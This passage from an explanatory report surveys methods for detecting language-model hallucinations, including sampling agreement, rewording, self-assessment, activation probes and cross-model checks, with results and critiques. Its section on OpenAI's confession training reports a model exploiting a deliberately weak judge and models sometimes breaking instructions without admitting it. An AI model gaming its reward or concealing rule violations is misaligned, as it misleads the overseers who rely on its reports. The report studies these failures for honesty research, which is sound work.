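The new measures were still based on the same three samples used to sort the errors. For a stricter test, Darshan and colleagues drew 18 samples per question from LLaDA, on 50 questions from each dataset, then used nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The gap remained on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but on PopQA it fell nearly to zero (0.07 for differing words and 0.02 for embeddings).

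The share of repeated errors is less certain than the gap. The main analysis treated two answers as the same if they had enough words in common. When Darshan and colleagues instead required each answer to imply the other, as in semantic entropy, the shares fell from 16–77 percent to 7–56 percent. Some of the counted errors are also doubtful. When asked about the religion of St George's Cathedral, Llama replied three times that there are several such cathedrals and it couldn't tell which one was meant. This was counted as a repeated error, though it is a reasonable answer. Darshan and colleagues found that models repeatedly declined to answer in at most 2.2 percent of the cases, but they checked only LLaDA and Dream.

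They also count a question as an error only if none of the three samples contains the right answer. This misses a common case, in which a model answers correctly once and wrongly twice. The question then counts as correct, although a user who asked once would probably have received a false answer.

Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. Both LLaDA and Dream answered 347 of their shared questions incorrectly. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated the same wrong answer while Dream gave varying wrong answers. The reverse happened on 17, and both models repeated their errors on 67. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA named *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. The correct answer was *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*. An operator therefore can't assume that the questions that produce repeated errors on one model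 will also do so on another.

### How much better the scores could get

A better formula might make more use of the differences between distributions, though no formula can separate identical ones. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated how much such formulas could still improve. For each question, they sampled ten answers and had a small model rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly each answer implies each of the others, giving a ten-by-ten grid of ratings. Semantic entropy and the average disagreement between pairs are both formulas that turn such a grid into a single score, as are several more elaborate methods.

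Xue and colleagues trained a *graph network* instead of proposing another formula. This neural network treats the answers as points and the ratings as links between them. It learned from labelled examples to predict from the grid whether the model's answer was false. If the training worked well, its performance on new examples should be close to the best any formula could achieve with the same grid.

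The experiment used Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, a set of general knowledge questions. In each of the six combinations of model and dataset, the best existing formula came close to the network's AUROC. No formula was best in all six, so an operator needs some labelled answers to choose one.

The estimated ceiling may be too low, because a small network can miss patterns that a better one would find, and the grid leaves out the wording of the answers, which carried some signal in Darshan and colleagues' data. Still, the estimate suggests that the remaining errors are hard to detect because the samples contain little evidence against them, not because researchers have used the wrong formula. The ceiling rose when Xue and colleagues added answers from a second model.

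### Newer closed models

Most measurements so far come from small or old open models. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested semantic entropy on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and the open Llama 3.3 70B. They used seven sets of tasks with 30 to 200 examples each and usually took ten samples per question. On GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy was between 0.48 and 0.62, well below the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for older models. In 39 to 99 percent of hallucinated cases, depending on the task, all of a model's samples fell into a single cluster, which makes the entropy zero.

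Not all of these were repeated errors. Pawar and colleagues clustered the answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which barely change when one figure in a paragraph is wrong. The 99 percent comes from summaries of financial texts that they had filled with confusable names and nearly equal amounts. On that task, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 for GPT-5.4. A version that uses the degrees of similarity directly, without clustering, reached 0.75, so the samples must have differed in ways that the clustering hid. On handwritten cheques, where one misread digit makes the answer wrong, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.77. On four of the other five tasks, the AUROC stayed below 0.65 even without clustering.

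A model's answers can also differ because a question has several accepted answers, as some in the AmbigQA dataset do. For example, the number of jurors in a criminal trial may be 6, 7, 12 or 15, depending on the jurisdiction. A model may give a different one of these numbers each time, and a detector that treats disagreement as error will block correct answers.

Raising the temperature might break up repeated errors, but its effect on detection varied by dataset when Pawar and colleagues tested classifiers that combine agreement with token probabilities. Going from a temperature of 0.5 to 1.2 raised the classifiers' average AUROC from 0.63 to 0.71 on HotpotQA but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.46 on AmbigQA.

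Token probabilities helped somewhat in detecting hallucinations that agreement between samples missed. Among questions whose samples all fell into one cluster, the typical hallucination had lower token probabilities than the typical sound answer on six of the seven tasks. But 21 to 56 percent of these hallucinations, depending on the task, had higher token probabilities than the median sound answer, so a check that adds token probabilities will still miss many of them.

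### High agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested agreement at a much larger scale and on harder questions. As coursework, 53 students in a graduate computer science class collected 265,000 samples from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per run of a question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. For each run, Ding compared self-consistency with whether the most common answer was right.

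Higher agreement among a model's answers was weakly associated with higher accuracy in every setting. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. On GPQA, the largest model's answers agreed with each other most, but that agreement had the weakest correlation with accuracy.

Ding's figures translate directly into an honesty gate that releases the most common answer whenever at least 80 percent of the samples agree on it. These are the results on GPQA:

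| Model | Wrong without a gate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

When GPT-4.1 reached 80 percent agreement on an answer, that answer was wrong 48 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval: 40 to 56 percent). The gate would have held back almost a quarter of the answers and lowered the error rate by only four percentage points. It worked much better on the smaller model with step-by-step reasoning, where the error rate fell by a third.

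For 28 percent of the GPQA questions, everyone in the class who ran the question on GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement, even though they had written their own prompts. But on average, only two or three people ran each question in a given setting.

The multiple-choice format explains part of this agreement. A model may favour an option for its position in the list rather than its content, and so choose the same letter repeatedly. Ding ran 48 questions in their original order and in two shuffled orders, with 50 samples each. GPT-4.1 settled on the same content in all three orders on only 56 percent of the questions, and the mini model on 35 percent. Shuffling lowered the mini model's accuracy from 50 to 29 percent and GPT-4.1's from 46 to 39 percent, although the size of these drops is uncertain with so few questions. Both models chose option D about 15 percent of the time, regardless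 of its content, compared with the 25 percent expected from an even spread. Free-text questions have no option positions, so this source of false agreement should disappear there.

Ding also found a minority of GPQA questions that look ambiguous or mislabelled, including one that the models consistently answered against the official key. If the key is wrong, strong agreement on another option isn't a hallucination. The 48 percent figure is therefore probably too high, but Ding doesn't estimate by how much.

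The class didn't record which exact versions of the models they used. In May 2026 Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions from April 2025, on 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's, 89 percent against 82 percent on average, and both models were right on 48 percent of the questions. So the pattern doesn't seem to come from a change of version. But these models are now old and none of them is a reasoning model, so the error rate is weak evidence about current models. A small check on three Claude models did show a similar pattern. The largest model's answers agreed with each other most, but it wasn't the most accurate.

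### False claims that follow from false claims

Detectors can also miss errors in a long answer because the model bases each new sentence on the text before it, including any false claims. If a biography gives a chemist the wrong university, the next sentence may name a supervisor who taught there. That supervisor is a natural continuation given the wrong university, so the model may assign the name a high probability.

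In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied this effect in small Qwen3 models. A Claude model with web search checked the claims in their long answers and marked those it could not support. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was. The risk was 1.08 times as high as after a supported claim for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion weights, and 1.71 times as high for the model with 8 billion.

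Chakrabarti argues that detectors based on sampling can't see what drives these chains. The argument compares the model's probability for each possible next token x, p_M(x), with that of a stronger model, p_O(x). Their disagreement is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

and its average square, over the tokens the first model might write, splits into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

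The variance is large when the two models disagree much more about some tokens than about others. Chakrabarti calls this variance risk and finds that it stays high for several tokens after a false claim begins, while the first model's own uncertainty falls back within about one token. Calculating the variance requires the stronger model's probabilities, which a detector that samples only the first model doesn't have.

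This is a more specific form of the argument about identical distributions. It proves that nobody can calculate the risk from the first model alone, but we need experiments to find out whether that model's uncertainty is a poor guide to the risk.

Chakrabarti's "blindness" test compares the semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in an answer with that of the unbroken run of unsupported claims after it. In four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, the average entropy of the follow-on claims was 28 to 34 percent lower. These results suggest that a gate with a fixed entropy threshold would tend to stop the first false claim more readily than the ones that depend on it. The follow-on claims also outnumbered the first ones, 10,900 to 2,858.

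The entropy fell by only about a third, so "blindness" overstates the result. The test also covers only unsupported claims. A gate has to tell false claims from true ones, and without the entropy of the true claims, we can't say how much worse a gate would do on the follow-on errors. Chakrabarti tested small models and ran them without their reasoning stage.

Chakrabarti expects SelfCheckGPT to have the same weakness but didn't test it. SelfCheckGPT may not have it, because it samples whole new passages from the original prompt, so they don't build on the first false claim. If the chemist's university was a random guess, most of the new passages will name a different one and won't mention the supervisor either, so the follow-on claim should look suspect. The check would fail if the model named the same wrong university each time, because the sentences that build on it could then also repeat.

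### What agreement is still good for

Low agreement is a more useful signal than high agreement. In Ding's data, about 65 percent of the GPT-4.1 answers with less than 80 percent agreement were wrong, so they were worth checking. Many of the answers with higher agreement were also wrong.

Operators who already take many samples and return the most common answer can also use agreement to save money. In a simulation on the collected samples, Ding stopped sampling as soon as a clear consensus formed. This cut the average from 50 samples per question to 20 without changing the error rate. Stopping early makes sense even when the most common answer is wrong, as long as further samples are unlikely to change it.

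Using agreement to decide when to call a larger model worked less well. Ding simulated a system that starts with a cheap model and passes low-agreement questions to more expensive ones. At best it answered 36 percent of the GPQA questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 mini alone answered 40 percent correctly. The low-agreement questions were harder, but GPT-4.1 was no better at them, and its answers agreed with each other more often when they were wrong.

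## Rephrasing the question, asking the model and reading its internal activity

Resampling misses an error when the model gives the same wrong answer each time. A user can instead rephrase the question or ask the model whether its answer is right. The model's maker can also read the activations behind the answer. Any of these may provide evidence that the repeated answers don't, without a second model or an outside source.

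### Changing the wording

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, give the example of a model that was asked whether 3691 is a prime number. It answered no, on the grounds that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13, and further samples also said no. But 3691 is prime, and the same model answered yes to "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?" and to two other rewordings. (Resampling did leave a clue here. One sample gave the divisors as 7 and 19, but the check treated the answers as agreeing because they all said no.)

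SAC3 automates this. The model first writes ten rewordings of the question, and a second prompt removes any whose meaning has changed. The model answers each remaining version once. Another prompt then asks whether the new question and answer, taken together, mean the same as the original pair. It has to compare pairs because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" The suspicion score is the share of pairs that don't match. (SAC3 also has a part that puts the questions to a second model.)

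On 500 questions about prime numbers, GPT-3.5's AUROC was 0.66 with resampling and 0.99 with rewording. On 500 questions about US senators, rewording raised it from 0.56 to almost 1. These results are weaker than they look because Zhang and colleagues wrote the wrong answers themselves, and the right answer was "yes" to every question about primes and "no" to every question about senators. A model that said yes to every reworded question about primes would get a perfect score without knowing anything about primes.

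The tests on open questions are more informative, because GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong answers and people checked them. In these tests, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA and from 0.71 to 0.77 on Natural Questions. GPT-4 improved by similar amounts. The gains diminished after about five rewordings.

Rewording can correct an error only if the model answers some version of the question correctly. Kim and colleagues measured how often this happens with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. They reworded the questions that a model got wrong and asked them again under three instructions and five sampling settings. With ten rewordings, 62 percent of the wrong answers became right in at least one of these combinations. In another 2 percent of cases, the model never gave the right answer but expressed doubt at some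 point. In the remaining 36 percent, it did neither.

The 36 percent is an upper limit, since another rewording might still produce the right answer, but the labels changed little after about ten rewordings.

The 62 percent should not be read as a detection rate, because for the median correctable question only 17 percent of rewordings produced the right answer with Gemma and 13 percent with Llama. If each rewording has an independent 13 percent chance, a user who tries five will see the right answer at least once about half the time, and a user who tries ten will see it about three-quarters of the time. Even when the right answer appears in ten tries, it will usually appear only once or twice, and the user won't know which answer is right. An operator who releases the most common answer will still release the false one. An operator who blocks an answer whenever a single sample disagrees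 will also block many good answers.

Some of the uncorrected errors may still be detectable, because the model may give a different wrong answer to each version of the question. Detection depends on how much more the wrong answers vary across wordings than the right ones do, which the two shares don't measure.

Letting the model decline made a bigger difference. Kim and colleagues added an instruction that ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know." The share of errors that persisted in every combination without any sign of doubt fell from 36 to 4 percent, while the share with doubt but no right answer rose from 2 to 32 percent. Such an instruction is easy for a user to try. But a single "I don't know" in any combination moved an error into the second group. Kim and colleagues applied these labels only to questions the model had got wrong, so the figures don't measure how often it would decline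 a question it had answered correctly.

The errors that remained were harder to detect. When the models were not invited to decline, seven existing uncertainty-based detectors missed about a third of both correctable and uncorrected errors. When the models were invited to decline, the detectors missed 50 percent of the few remaining uncorrected errors and 36 percent of the correctable ones. Results varied widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for the 50 percent figure. Miss rates also have to be read alongside false-alarm rates, because a detector could avoid missing any errors by flagging every answer.

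### Asking the model about its answer

A user can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. Kim and colleagues did this on about 9,000 questions and found that models from several families reported high confidence in wrong answers. Almost all the near-zero scores came from questions the model had declined to answer, so the number added little to what the wording of the answer already showed.

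Another method, usually called *P(True)*, shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of the token for "true" or "correct". The suspicion score is one minus this probability. A model might write "correct" for two answers but give that word a probability of 0.95 for one and 0.60 for the other, a difference the text alone wouldn't show. Customers can use P(True) only if the service returns token probabilities.

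Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with sampling and with probes in *OpenHalDet*. They ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same answers for every detector and the same five extra samples for those that needed them. The table gives the AUROC of some of these detectors, averaged over eight sets of questions, for the four open models they tested most fully. SAPLMA, MIND and CCS are probes.

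| Detector | Access needed | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction version) | Text | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SAPLMA | Internal activity | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
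| MIND | Internal activity | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| CCS | Internal activity | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Li and colleagues conclude that comparing samples is generally more informative than asking for a confidence figure. On these questions, that held for the Llama models, but on the Qwen models the two methods did about equally well and P(True) clearly beat both. Meyer and colleagues found that asking for confidence did better than comparing samples on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, so the ranking from small open models may not carry over to large commercial ones. The best probes did well on all four models, but CCS shows that access to activations doesn't guarantee a good detector.

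Asking a model to reason before it judges can help it detect false statements. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo change one detail in each of 26,803 true sentences to make it false, and then asked the same model whether the results contained misinformation. It caught 21.9 percent of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58.2 percent when it reasoned step by step. About 84 percent of the sentences it flagged using step-by-step reasoning were false.

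Detection depended on the model's knowledge of the subject. GPT-3.5 caught more than 80 percent of the false sentences about geography and companies, but less than 40 percent of those about people and entertainment. It also did better on subjects whose Wikipedia pages have more views. These falsehoods are an easy case, because the model was given each true sentence and asked to write a false version. When the model gives a false answer by mistake, it may have no true one to compare it with.

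### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report on its own answers. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, it receives a message requesting a confession, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it broke a rule.

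In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. OpenAI also trained a model with a deliberately weak judge. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate during training, apparently because admitting the exploit was easier than inventing a convincing cover story.

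The 4.4 percent averages tests meant to provoke hallucinations with tests of scheming, cheating and ignored instructions, so it isn't a detection rate for false answers. OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confident hallucinations are usually mistakes the model hasn't realised it made.

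The model can find the violation in the letter by counting the words again, because everything it needs is in the text. But if a model has learned that Masahito Noto plays baseball, checking the answer means recalling the same false fact. It can then report that it answered truthfully, and the report is accurate according to what it has learned.

More confession training might not fix this. OpenAI points out that the method doesn't need labels for whether the model complied, which are often unavailable. But without the correct answer about which sport Noto plays, the judge can't penalise a confession for missing the error. The training can teach a model to report problems it has detected, including doubt it left out of its answer, but it can't supply the correct fact.

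### How a probe reads activations

For each token it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers at every layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the list has 3,584 entries. A *linear probe* turns one such list into a suspicion score. Its builder starts with a collection of answers already labelled right or wrong, runs them through the model, and saves the list from a chosen layer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1:

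p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b the constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until wrong answers tend to score high and right ones low. The weights then stay fixed, and the probe can score new answers while the model writes them.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label the details in thousands of answers as supported or not. A detail's score is the highest score of any token in it, because often only one part is wrong, such as the last digits of a year. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

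| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long medical answers (none in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics problems (none in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 |

A stronger version, which also trains small additions to the model, reached 0.90 on the long factual answers, but when it falsely flagged 10 percent of the supported details, it caught only about 70 percent of the invented ones. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe on SimpleQA to stop an answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. They report that cutting hallucinations meaningfully this way also lost about half of the correct answers, and they don't consider the method ready for practical use.

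Their labels contain errors too. In a test on Wikipedia passages with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling system found 81 percent of those errors and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details. A probe's score against such labels could be too high if the probe has learned the labeller's mistakes, or too low if it hasn't.

Probes are most interesting for errors the model makes with high certainty, because its sampled answers then vary little. In tests by Simhi and colleagues, an ordinary linear probe did almost as well on these errors as on hallucinations overall, unlike methods based on prompts or certainty. Training the probe on a larger share of high-certainty errors improved it further, and it beat the other methods by 1 to 5 percentage points, but many of these errors still went undetected.

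Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern among the errors that no rewording corrected. Detectors that read internal activity caught more of these than of the correctable errors, while detectors that read the model's expressed doubt did worst on them. The first group had only four methods and the second had two, with one method in both, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Whether probes work in new settings

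A probe could learn the peculiarities of its training questions and fail on other questions. Within one kind of task, this problem seems modest. When Simhi and colleagues trained probes on errors from one of their prompt styles and tested them on the others, the probes performed within about 5 percentage points of probes trained on the style being tested.

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe still works on sets of questions it wasn't trained on. Their probe is a small neural network rather than a single weighted sum. Using Qwen2.5 7B, they trained it on one of four sets, including trivia, Google searches and multiple-choice exam questions, and tested it on the others without retraining. Most AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.93.

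Probes transfer less well from short answers to long ones than from long to short. In Obeso and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on trivia questions scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers did. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. A probe trained on trivia is therefore likely to do worse on reports and essays than one trained on long answers.

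All these tests used open models. The maker of a closed model could run the same kind of probe on every answer and return the score with the text. This would add very little computation, since Bhatnagar and colleagues' probe needs less than 0.1 percent of the computation for a single token. One version can run before the answer begins. Customers can't use such a probe on a closed model unless the maker offers it.

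As a partial workaround, a customer can feed the closed model's answer into an open model and run a probe on the open model's activations. Obeso and colleagues tried this with five open models, and the AUROC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when a probe scored another model's text instead of its own model's. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model hasn't learned enough for its probe to identify a larger model's correct answers. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to check a leading closed model this way. The score also depends on what the open model has learned, so this is effectively a check against a second model.

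### Falsehood or uncertainty

Probes are trained on labels that mark answers as true or false. But a probe can do well by picking up anything that tends to go with false answers, and uncertainty is the obvious candidate. One version of Bhatnagar and colleagues' probe uses only the model's activations on the question, before the model has written anything, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87 on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 7B. With no answer to check, it must be estimating whether the model is likely to answer correctly, and Bhatnagar and colleagues describe it as detecting signals of uncertainty. Adding the answer's activations raised the AUROC to 0.94.

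CCS, the weakest probe in Li and colleagues' table, looks for something closer to truth. It searches without labels for a pattern in which a claim and its opposite receive probabilities that add up to one, as they should if exactly one is true. Li and colleagues used labels only to decide which end of the resulting scale meant "false". CCS's AUROC of 0.54 to 0.62 suggests this pattern usually has little to do with whether an answer is correct.

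Probes that work on other models' text have no access to the writer's hesitation, so they must be detecting something else, probably a poor fit between the statement and what the reading model has learned. This is closer to checking a fact, but only against the reading model's own memory.

There is good reason to expect probes to catch some repeated errors. Text-based checks miss these errors because the samples are identical, but the activations behind a right answer and a wrong one can still differ. A model may have the right answer stored and fail to use it, as in Simhi and colleagues' experiments, or it may always write its best guess while its activations reflect that it is guessing.

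The objection is much weaker when the model has learned the falsehood itself. Suppose it learned two people's birth dates from equally many web pages, but one of the dates is an error that the pages copied from each other. The model learned both dates in the same way, so a probe could separate them only by something that happens to correlate with falsehood, such as the topic or the style of the sources.

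The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' comparison, which included TruthfulQA, the set of common misconceptions. On three of their models, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC fell from 0.84–0.92 on TriviaQA to about 0.66 on TruthfulQA. P(True) fell even further, from 0.76–0.88 to 0.55–0.60. SAPLMA fell less, from 0.83–0.92 to 0.75–0.86.

This result has two possible explanations besides the probe detecting falsehoods the models had learned. SAPLMA was trained on labelled answers to other TruthfulQA questions, so it may have learned to recognise popular myths. The models had also probably learned the well-known corrections along with the myths, so the probe may have detected a conflict between the two. Neither effect would help much with the copied birth date, because the wrong date looks like any other and the model has never seen the right one.

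## Asking other models the same question

A cross-model check puts the same question to a second model. That model was trained on a different selection of text and went through different post-training, so it may not share a falsehood that the first one repeats.

In one test, Xue and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". It answered Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea once. The correct answer is Chris Rea, so the model repeated an error with a self-consistency of 0.9. Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model, answered Chris Rea all ten times.

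The disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong, but not which one. That is enough for a gate that blocks or escalates doubtful answers. Choosing the right answer takes more models. Asking Llama ten times and taking its most common answer would still have given Elkie Brooks, which is wrong. But suppose five models answer the question, two name Chris Rea, and the other three each name a different singer. Chris Rea, the correct answer, wins with two votes even though most of the models are wrong.

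The vote works only if the models' wrong answers differ from each other. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured part of this with the *error correlation* between two sets of answers, which is 0 if failures in one set are unrelated to failures in the other and 1 if both sets always fail on the same questions. The average was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models of different sizes from the Qwen family, and 0.47 for models from four developers. A second model's errors are therefore more independent than a second sample's, but still overlap a lot. Using a different model seems to matter more than using one from a different developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that judge other models' answers. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one, and the most independent combination mixed leading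 commercial models with open ones.

SAC3, the method that rewords questions, was an early detector with a cross-model step. Zhang and colleagues asked a second model the original question and its rewordings, then added the share of mismatched answers to the rewording score. With the open model Guanaco 33B checking GPT-3.5, the AUROC rose from 0.81 with rewording alone to 0.87 on HotpotQA, but stayed at 0.77 on Natural Questions. In a test made up entirely of false answers to questions about US senators, adding the second model lowered the share caught from 97 percent to 86 percent. Guanaco had refused to answer many of the questions, so a cross-model check needs a separate rule for refusals.

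### Combining self-agreement and cross-model agreement

Xue and colleagues combine the two kinds of agreement in one suspicion score:

(1 − λ) · MPD(self) + λ · MPD(cross)

MPD (mean pairwise distance) is one minus the average rating in a grid. The "self" grid is the ten-by-ten grid from the self-agreement test, which rates how strongly the first model's answers imply each other. The "cross" grid compares the first model's ten answers with ten from the second model. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second model counts.

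For the song, suppose every rating is exactly 0 or 1. In the self grid, the nine "Elkie Brooks" answers match each other and the one "Chris Rea" answer matches itself, so 82 of the 100 cells match and the MPD is 0.18. In the cross grid, only the "Chris Rea" answer matches Mixtral's ten, so the MPD is 0.90. The actual values were 0.183 and 0.922, because the ratings are not exactly 0 or 1. With λ = 0.5, the combined score is 0.55. If Mixtral had also said Elkie Brooks every time, it would have been below 0.2.

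If the second model were always right, the average rating in the cross grid would be the share of the first model's answers that are true. Real models make mistakes, so the best λ depends on how good the second model is. With a well-chosen λ, this simple formula came close to the best performance a trained network could reach using both grids. Even a weaker second model improved detection when Llama 3 70B answered TriviaQA.

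### How a saving lets repeated errors through

A large second model is expensive. Xue and colleagues estimate that checking a model with 7 billion weights against one with 70 billion adds ten times the original computation. They therefore propose a procedure that consults the second model on only some questions:

1. Sample ten answers from the first model and compute MPD(self).
2. If it is below a threshold t₁, accept the answer. If it is above a higher threshold t*, treat the answer as a hallucination.
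3. If it is in between, sample ten answers from the second model and compute MPD(cross). Accept the answer if this is below a third threshold, t₂.

The operator decides what share of questions may go to the second model and sets t* accordingly. The other two thresholds come from a set of labelled questions.

The tests covered 20 pairs of models on SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC over self-consistency averaged 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Keeping 95 percent of that gain required using the second model on 86.5 percent of the SQuAD questions, 78.5 percent of the TriviaQA questions and 72 percent of the Natural Questions. The procedure therefore avoided using the second model on 13.5 to 28 percent of questions, depending on the dataset.

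The rule saves work by skipping the second model, but it also skips it for repeated errors, which resampling can't catch. The song has an MPD(self) of 0.183, so with any t₁ above that, the rule would accept "Elkie Brooks" in step 2 without consulting Mixtral, which answered correctly all ten times. If Llama had named Elkie Brooks all ten times, the MPD would have been close to zero, and the rule would have accepted the answer with almost any t₁.

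The average AUROC hardly shows this, because 5 percent of a gain of 0.10 is only 0.005. Xue and colleagues don't report separate results for repeated errors, and the questions they skipped include some that the procedure rejected outright. Suppose an operator accepts the 200 most consistent answers out of 1,000 without checking them against the second model, and 20 of them are wrong. The operator saves 2,000 samples from the second model but releases all 20 errors, including any that the second model would have contradicted.

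Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) criticise the rule for this reason in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on ten tasks and split each model's answers into three groups by self-agreement, or how much the model's samples agreed. Cross-model disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones best in the group with the highest self-agreement, and less well as self-agreement fell. Even among the 5 percent of answers with the highest self-agreement, cross-model disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

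Hamidieh and colleagues' score adds the disagreement among the model's own answers to how much more the model disagrees with other models than with itself. The model's disagreement with itself cancels out, so the sum is its average disagreement with the other models. This is Xue and colleagues' formula with λ set to 1, averaged over several second models. Hamidieh and colleagues kept the total number of answers the same by taking two from each of five models instead of ten from one, and the combined score still ranked wrong answers above right ones better than self-agreement did. It worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions.

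The simplest way to fix the two-stage rule is to drop t₁. The gate would still reject answers with very low self-agreement without using the second model, but it would check all the others. Skipping the check on low-agreement answers is safer than skipping it on high-agreement ones, because the gate can then only err by rejecting correct answers. However, many models usually have high self-agreement, so the second model would have to check most questions.

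An operator can then reduce the number of samples per question instead. Any one of Mixtral's ten answers would have exposed the error about the song. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) goes further by measuring how improbable the first model's answer is under the second model, so the second model doesn't have to generate an answer. This requires the second model's token probabilities, which an open model provides even when the first model is closed.

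### A panel of models

Liu tested a panel of four models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. In the main experiment, Qwen wrote 12 candidate answers to each question, and the other three models each answered it once without seeing the candidates. The procedure then chose the candidate that matched the most panel members' answers. If candidates tied, it chose the most frequent one.

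Liu compared this with two ways of choosing that use only one model. Self-consistency takes the most common of the 12 candidates. The other method has a single model score each candidate from 0 to 10 and takes the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly. The last column shows how often at least one candidate was right, which is the best that any method of choosing could do.

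| Benchmark | Questions | Self-consistency | Model scores candidates | Panel | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
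| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

The panel beat self-consistency on all seven benchmarks, but by very different amounts. The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to six questions, and the gain on GPQA could be due to chance. Elsewhere, Liu also reports 33.3 percent for the same panel on AIME 2025, which would mean no gain. When DeepSeek generated the candidate answers instead, the panel again gained 20 points on AIME 2024 and about 7 on GPQA, but none on AIME 2025 or GSM8K.

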